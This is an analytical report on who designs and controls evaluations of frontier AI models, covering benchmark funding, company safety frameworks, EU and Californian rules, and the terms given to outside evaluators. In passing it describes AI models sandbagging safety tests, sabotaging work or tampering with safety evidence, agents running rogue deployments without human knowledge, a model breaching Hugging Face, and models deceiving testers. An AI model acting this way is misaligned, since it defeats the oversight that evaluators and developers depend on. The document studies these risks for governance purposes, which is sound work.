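The same research coalition, EvalEval, had earlier studied who tests for social impacts such as bias, privacy and carbon emissions. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) graded 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The grades measured detail, not quality. A report got 0 if it did not mention an impact and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the test. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders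 2.64. Part of this gap comes from the sampling, because the researchers searched for outside papers on these topics but graded developers' reports whether or not they covered them.

Developers' reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, even though some of the same companies had reported it before. In interviews, one person at a for-profit developer called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies preferred to report nothing. Another said that evaluations are often run only if they help the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation.

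### Funding and access: FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI's o3 model scored just over 25% when the company demonstrated it in December 2024, and Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models had scored less than 2%. The public learned on the same day that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that four earlier versions of the FrontierMath paper had not mentioned the funding, and that many people, including contractors working on the problems, had not known about it.

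Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions and owned them. OpenAI had access to the questions and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. A developer with that access could train a model on the problems or, less obviously, test several versions of a model on them and keep the one that scored best.

In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material and had fully supported the holdout set. Epoch also argued that AI companies benefit from tests their models have not seen. One commenter advised getting the agreement in writing. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide the development of o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician,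 Elliot Glazer, who thought OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set. Epoch also promised to tell future contributors more about funding and data access.

None of this shows that OpenAI misused the problems. The 50-question holdout set is a sensible but limited safeguard, because a model whose true score is 25% would usually score anywhere from about 13% to 37% on it. Epoch could therefore detect heavy training on the other 250 questions, but probably not an advantage of a few percentage points.

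### Private tests on a public ranking

LMArena ranks models by the votes of visitors, who compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the one they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that LMArena let a few large developers test many unreleased variants in private and publish only the scores they liked. They identified 27 variants that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete in the ranking.

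Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when nobody cheats. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good variants, and chance typically moves each rating by 10 points in either direction. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average, an advantage over a rival that submitted only one variant.

LMArena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models was public and open to every developer, and that a developer who chose to submit fewer models was not treated unfairly. It also saw little point in publishing scores for models that nobody could use. These are fair points about the rules, and testing several variants is a reasonable way to find a better model if the variants really differ. Lucky early votes also matter less as new votes come in after release. But equal rules favour developers that can afford to build 27 variants, and readers of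 the ranking could not see how many variants a developer had tested to get its score.

A ranked model may not be the one that people can use. *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks* (Deshmukh, 2026) describes the criticism of Meta for submitting a specially optimised version of Llama 4 Maverick when the public version reportedly performed worse.

### One model, two setups

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in game-like environments. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the perfect score, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*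 (2026). Astra was therefore almost 9 points behind Fable on the standard setup, though it is 21 points ahead if their best-known scores are compared.

There is a good case for the adapted setup. If customers can use the same setup, 100% is closer to what they will get, and a standard setup that happens to suit one company's models is not neutral either. An evaluator looking for the limits of a model's abilities should also want strong elicitation. The standard setup is better for comparing models, provided its designers have not accidentally favoured one of them. The two scores measure different things, so reporting only one can mislead readers.

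Readers usually cannot check how a test was set up. In the Evaluation Cards audit, Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answer. They also compared developers' reports with outside reports for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The outside reports included 16.6% of these details on average, and the developers' reports included none. Spending can also affect scores. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on an earlier ARC-AGI test.

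### Answer keys have authors too

The people who write a benchmark's answers can make mistakes, which strong models now expose. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got 49 right. Several of its answers were first marked wrong, but they turned out to be correct and the human solutions contained errors. Each correction raised the model's score by two percentage points because there were only 50 questions.

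FrontierMath had a similar problem on a larger scale. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. About a year and a half earlier, people arguing over o3's score had worried more about who could see the answers than about whether the answers were right.

Corrections can introduce their own bias. An author is most likely to recheck a question when a strong model's answer differs from the answer key. If a model makes the same mistake as the author, nobody has a reason to recheck the question, and the wrong answer still counts as correct. Checking a random sample of all the questions would avoid this, but it takes more of the experts' time.

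Benchmark writers can instead ask questions that nobody has answered yet. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a newer collection of unsolved problems. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board decides which are notable enough. A computer must be able to check the solution, so the person who writes the problem doesn't need to know it. This requirement excludes any problem whose solution is a proof that a person would have to read.

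### What developers contribute

There are good reasons for developers to stay involved in benchmarks. Hard questions are expensive. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve and the hardest take days, and Epoch approached several possible funders before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. Koch and colleagues point out that when rich institutions pay for a dataset, poorer ones can use it too, and that some datasets need material that few others have, such as logs from self-driving cars.

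Developers also know things that outsiders cannot learn by testing a model, including how much electricity its training used and who labelled its data. In the social-impact study by Reuel and colleagues, only about 8% of developers' release reports included any information about the labour behind data and content moderation, and outside sources could supply little of what was missing.

However, a company can fund a benchmark without seeing its answers, and OpenAI could have funded all 300 FrontierMath questions this way. It might not have been willing to pay as much, because without its own copy of the test it would have had to let somebody else test its models, rather than running the test whenever it liked.

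## Who decides which tests must be run before a frontier model is released?

The company that built the model mostly decides. Neither the EU's rules nor California's name a particular test that a frontier model must pass. Both require large developers to explain how they look for severe risks, and leave the details to the developers' own safety frameworks. In these documents, a company lists the dangers it will test for, sets thresholds, and describes what it will do when a model reaches one.

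### Three company frameworks

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic's policy page (2026). The policy has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower of these if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new type. The third threshold covers models that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage their work, for example by tampering with evidence about the safety of their successors. The fourth covers the automation of research, above all AI research.

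OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs them while still in development. OpenAI adds a danger to this list only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability behind it.

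Because a danger must be measurable, which dangers count depends partly on what people know how to test. If nobody knows how to test for a danger, OpenAI can put it on a second list of research topics. Dangers on that list, which include nuclear threats and "sandbagging" (where a model underperforms in a safety test), have no thresholds of their own.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

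Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds this odd, although he understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) nevertheless proposes legally requiring developers to test for risks that include offensive cyber operations.

The companies also set different thresholds for the same danger. Anthropic and OpenAI both worry that AI could speed up AI research until nobody can keep up with the risks. Anthropic's threshold is crossed if the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, or if models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost. If a normal year of progress is worth a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the pace is worth an 81-fold increase. OpenAI's Critical threshold is crossed by a superhuman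 research agent, or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. If both companies measured from the same baseline, a threefold acceleration would cross Anthropic's threshold but not necessarily OpenAI's.

The consequences of crossing the threshold also differ. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's policy calls for ambitious security projects, closer monitoring of its internal AI work, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert.

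### Who makes the decision inside the company

At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other companies already create. The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

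Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each release. It must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those already analysed, so a modest upgrade can be released without one.

At OpenAI, employees write the tests or adopt existing ones. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders approves the company's account of how each kind of harm could happen and recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind also leaves these decisions to internal governance bodies. No regulator has a vote under any of the three frameworks.

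### How thresholds change

In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapons. The earlier threshold, introduced in its March 2025 policy, covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. The current one covers models that can substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic (2026) said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". That aim is legitimate, since a vague threshold lets a company reach whatever verdict it likes. But Mowshowitz worries that the new wording covers only one route to a weapon. A model might, for instance, let a team of ordinary biologists try far more designs than before, even if it couldn't match a leading specialist on any of them.

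Anthropic gave a fuller explanation when it revised the threshold for automated research in July. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace, and AI tools bring it back to normal. The tools have doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might simply continue instead of accelerating. A reader can disagree with this reasoning, but at least has something to disagree with. (In November 2026 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on the progress it expected.)

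The first version of OpenAI's framework included persuasion as a risk category, with a Critical level for models that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025 because persuasion did not fit its new criteria for severe harm. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that developers should still test for a danger even if society as a whole has to respond to it. Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two companies could have agreed on all the evidence and still disagreed about whether this kind of harm belongs in a document about catastrophes.

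On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed that it had paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold, and it promised to revise its framework. By 1 September it had concluded, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra met the framework's Critical threshold.

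OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing an unwelcome result and accepting expensive delays. It also had good reasons to revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that much of the framework dated back to 2023. But some Astra training continued under tighter security while other work stopped, and OpenAI decided whether that was cautious enough. The company also began rewriting its own rule less than a month after judging its model against it.

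Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold, or find a way around it, when a model crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to act with care when a model is obviously dangerous but falls short of a threshold on a technicality. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made mostly good release decisions so far, but he objects to changing or avoiding thresholds because they are meant to commit companies to a response in advance. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but wants them to need a much stronger reason when a release is pending.

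Anthropic has also changed what a threshold commits it to. Until February 2026, its policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to meet those recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better to be honest about such limits than to retain commitments a company won't honour. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that Anthropic's new risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

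### What public bodies require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused.

Developers that sign the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks themselves. They choose their own test methods, but these must be at least state of the art. The Code gives examples, such as benchmarks and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Developers also write their own criteria for acceptable risk, which they must justify and which must include a margin for error. They must hold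 a model back if its risk is not acceptable.

Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or they have searched and found nobody suitable. The AI Act separately allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself, in which case the Commission would choose the test.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to describe their own tests but doesn't prescribe any. They must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds, and then comply with it. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but they don't need the state's approval.

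SB 53 defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, through one of a few specified routes, such as help with weapons or an AI system that evades its developer's control. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people. An incident that killed 200 people could therefore count as a catastrophe under Californian law but fall well below the level for which OpenAI designed its framework. OpenAI works on smaller harms by other means, and in May 2026 it published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices line up with SB 53 and the EU Code. Anthropic also handles legal definitions in separate documents. A company can thus have one set of definitions for the law and another for the framework that governs its own decisions.

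The table compares which dangers the frameworks and rules single out.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with no meaningful human oversight |
| Misaligned or uncontrolled AI | Yes | Research topic | Exploratory | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not one of the four | No |
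| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Weapons are the only category with an unqualified yes in every column. Many harms that worry a hospital or a job applicant, such as bad medical advice or unfair treatment, do not appear at all. These documents are about catastrophes, and companies address other harms elsewhere, but an ordinary harm can affect millions of people without reaching a threshold.

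Government institutes choose their own tests, but they have depended on developers for access to unreleased models. In 2025, the US Commerce Department gave CAISI its current name and role, telling it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The same year, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Elected governments and their appointees chose these priorities, so the priorities have some democratic authority, but a change of government can change what the institutes test.

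Both institutes belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In their July 2026 guidance on automated tests, the members agreed on how to run a test well, starting from a clear purpose, but did not say what evaluators should test first.

### Proposals in the US Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three major bills that would give the federal government more say, but none has become law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

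The proposals differ in how much power they would give the regulator. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This approval power could matter more than who writes the tests, because a regulator that can refuse approval can also reject a developer's tests as inadequate. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

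Some developers are also asking for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that the law require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. He is partly asking the government to bind Anthropic's competitors to rules that Anthropic has begun to follow voluntarily. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment, and concludes that third parties should probably decide which developers have made an adequate case.

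### Are evaluations "standards"?

Laws and policy documents often describe evaluations as standards, or as steps towards them. The AI Act requires developers to use "standardised protocols", and SB 53 requires them to explain how they take account of national and international standards. The word "standard" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean a shared unit of measurement, such as the metre, which leaves people free to decide how long a table should be. It can also mean a requirement, such as the minimum weight a ladder must bear, which sets how much risk to its users is acceptable.

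Most evaluations of frontier models depend on criteria that someone has to choose. To test whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, someone must decide who counts as a novice, how much help counts, and what to compare the model with. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. If it used the tools of 2025, the same model would probably seem to add less, because people in the comparison group would already have capable chatbots.

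Legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making would happen in private standards bodies, which have little experience of fundamental rights and in which the people affected have little influence. Under EU law, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is generally presumed to comply with the law. If the standard contains a debatable judgement about acceptable risk, that judgement gains legal force without a legislature having voted on it.

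This is a good reason to be suspicious of the label, but not of standards themselves. Common methods make it easier to compare results and find mistakes. A standards body could publish a method for measuring how much a model helps a novice, and leave a legislature or regulator to decide how much help is too much.

### The case for letting developers choose the tests

The best argument for the present arrangement is that nobody knows how to write a good test years in advance. Anthropic tried to in its first policy, in 2023, which specified certain evaluations and required a new round every three months. In 2024 the company reported that it had finished one round three days late to improve its elicitation, and had replaced placeholder tasks in an autonomy test with ones it considered better. A regulator checking for compliance might have objected to both changes, although both probably improved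 the tests. Anthropic then stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because they could miss new risks or raise alarms too early. It now has to argue that a model is safe enough, using whatever evidence seems best at the time.

Testing is still difficult. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, it admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A government that wrote a fixed test into law would have the same difficulty and would usually take longer to correct a mistake. Developers also have the engineers who know how to get the best performance out of a new model.

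But that knowledge does not always produce a good test. The same 2024 review found that some of Anthropic's tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had seriously understated the model's abilities, but a required outside check might have caught the omission earlier.

Testing methods are immature, which is a good reason to let developers change their tests but a much weaker reason to let them decide which dangers matter, how much risk other people should bear, or when to relax a threshold. The EU Code already partly separates these choices by specifying four risks and leaving the methods open, but it still lets each company write its own criteria for acceptable risk.

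A public body could take over more of those decisions without designing any tests. For instance, it could require developers to publish their thresholds before they evaluate a model, and to wait until the next model before loosening them. A company would sometimes have to hold back a harmless model because of a badly written rule. Mowshowitz thinks companies should be willing to accept that, but a developer with competitors close behind is unlikely to do so often unless those competitors have to as well.

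## How free are outside evaluators to choose their questions and publish their answers?

Developers choose most of the tests for frontier models, and outside evaluators are supposed to check the developers' work. To do that, evaluators need to be able to choose their own questions and methods, get access to the system, publish the results, and stay in business after a result the developer dislikes.

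Outside evaluators often have to give up one of these freedoms to get another. Someone who tested the hospital's chatbot through a public website could ask it anything and publish every answer, but would never see its hidden instructions or the complaints from other hospitals. A consultant working inside the company might see both, but under a contract that limits what they can publish.

### Choosing the question

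The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, gives three purposes for outside assessments: to confirm a company's claims, to add independent methods, and to supply expertise the company lacks. An evaluator brought in for any of these reasons will usually start from a question the company already has. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI went further in September 2026, publishing four priority areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow. Developers can usefully point out where they want help, but the most important question may be one they have not thought of or would prefer to avoid.

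A narrow question can limit an evaluator even when nobody interferes with the answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They could judge whether its argument was coherent, but they could not look for evidence that Anthropic had left out.

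METR had more say over the question in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It assessed whole companies instead of single models and did not tie its work to product releases, so no company could avoid the question by delaying a launch. But all four companies had to agree to take part, so METR could only ask questions they were willing to accept.

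Sometimes outside evaluators and developers want to know the same thing. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against the people overseeing them, began a pilot with OpenAI in November 2026. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its staff will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to align and control them. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on similar questions. Evaluators who want to study medical advice or the treatment of job applicants may find it harder to be invited, because OpenAI's first embedded assessments concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

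### What evaluators can see

Researchers often distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, as a customer would. Grey-box access adds some things customers don't get, such as the model's unedited reasoning or a version without safeguards. With white-box access, the evaluator can also examine the model's internal workings, including the numerical weights it learned in training.

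When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had roughly grey-box access. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a tool setup guide, and answers to a questionnaire. Such access can change the result. A version without safeguards shows what someone might get the model to do after bypassing them, and the raw reasoning may show any suspicion that the task was a test.

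Evaluators also need information and time. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that its own tests confirmed that they blocked every verified high-severity method of getting cyberattack help from the model. The institute had the expertise to check this claim, which may well be true, but did not get the chance to do so properly.

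A newer proposal, frontier AI auditing, covers the company as well as the model. Auditors would use secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against agreed standards. The proposal was developed by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), whose head, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI's founding paper had 47 co-authors and defined four AI Assurance Levels. The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

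An evaluator's access level describes what they can see, which is different from the assurance level, or how far a reader can rely on the conclusion. An evaluator could have white-box access to one model and still provide little assurance about a company that uses a more capable one internally. According to a summary by the consultancy RockCyber, the AVERI paper recommends the first assurance level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The paper describes the top two levels as infeasible for now, for technical and organisational reasons.

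### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, shortly after details of the Hugging Face break-in alarmed people in the field, several developers promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic committed to "embedded" evaluators, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access".

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

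- Evaluators should control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest. Frontier developers should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find.
- Each company should take in several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms. Companies should let them speak directly to the board and publish, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details.
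- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions or a reasonable choice of methods, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such conclusions.
- Evaluators should get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Anthropic came closest to the last condition. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team had six members, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

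OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviours such as deception. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

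Critics told NPR that OpenAI had promised more than this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule might well deter an employee with a serious worry from making contact. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

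A narrow pilot is a reasonable way to learn how to share secrets safely, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a more complete assessment in early 2027. OpenAI says the pilots meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible but points out that Altman's promise was much stronger. Mowshowitz seems right to treat the pilots as good news that falls short of that promise.

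### Choosing the method

Evaluators usually have more control over their methods than over their access, but the two are hard to separate. METR could use its own software tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol. Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests at OpenAI, but only on the models OpenAI provides.

Transluce will also read "select" internal evaluations. If a developer had 40 internal tests and showed an evaluator only its ten best, even a flawless review would give too favourable a picture of the other 30. The evaluator could avoid this by getting a list of all 40 and drawing its own sample. Transluce can request more material as it goes along. OpenAI decides whether to provide it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

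OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Companies have good reason to vet people who will see their confidential information, but they could also use this power to reject the person most likely to find a problem. It would help if evaluators reported rejections too.

### Permission to publish

METR had more editorial independence in its early 2026 pilot than in its previous work with companies. Each company shared its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response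 to their comments.

The terms still gave the companies considerable power. Before approving the use of its non-public information, a company could withdraw without the public finding out. All four participants completed the process, but readers cannot tell whether any other company started and dropped out. A company could also remove or anonymise non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

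METR also disclosed that its need for good working relationships with companies had affected its judgement. It contested relatively few redactions, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capability or safety. In some cases it dropped an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that wasn't particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, provided that flattering claims must meet the same standard. Regulators and customers lose more from the missing comparisons, because they may want to know which company is safest.

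METR stands by its conclusions. Few evaluators publish such a frank account of pressure on their own work, and this one shows that a company can influence a report without asking for changes.

Other METR projects gave companies more formal control. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes that did not affect the review's conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues had begun the work before Anthropic announced its new programme and expected different terms in future.

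A company's right to veto publication makes a series of published reviews harder to interpret, even if the company never uses it. Suppose METR wrote ten reviews, three of them damning, and the company blocked those three. The public would see seven reviews, each of which could truthfully report that the company had not vetoed it. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers can rule it out only if evaluators are free to announce that a review exists.

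The table shows how much the terms varied.

| Assessment | What the evaluator could see | What the company could do about publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, February to March 2026 | Most capable internal models, raw reasoning, other non-public information | Withdraw silently or withhold non-public facts, but not block the public report |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final model, "railfree" version, raw reasoning | Withhold approval |
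| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | The internal report only | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts | Request redactions; the agreement also bars results on internal-only models |

The newer agreements treat evidence and conclusions separately. Boero reports that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions of the METR team now working there. Anthropic can still remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Apollo similarly negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI.

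Companies have good reasons for some of these restrictions. A report could help attackers by explaining exactly how to defeat a safeguard, or reveal training methods to competitors. The forum's open letter allows redactions that protect security, privacy and intellectual property.

OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to justify on these grounds, because it covers a whole class of findings and not just sensitive details. If Transluce found that an internal-only model regularly deceived its testers, it could not publish the result. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report and could act on the finding, but the public would have to trust the committee to do so.

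### Conflicts of interest

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* describes it as a standard and checklist, and notes that Transluce founded and chairs the forum. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency, and evaluators can use it to show readers the terms they worked under. METR and Transluce have both adopted it.

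The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the forum's members are as independent as they appear. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he reports that billionaires who have invested in AI companies also fund charities, that these charities fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have materially less trust in the assessment. He thinks people would be suspicious if oil investors funded the evaluators of BP and Shell through a charity.

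People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, but he found the standard full of loopholes. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on 3 December, starts with a loophole about employment. The checklist includes a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no.

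He is right about that question. In his example, METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company and the checklist still recorded "No". But his source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures in the assessment, so readers did learn about the conflict. AEF-1 also has a broader condition, that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and job talks would surely count.

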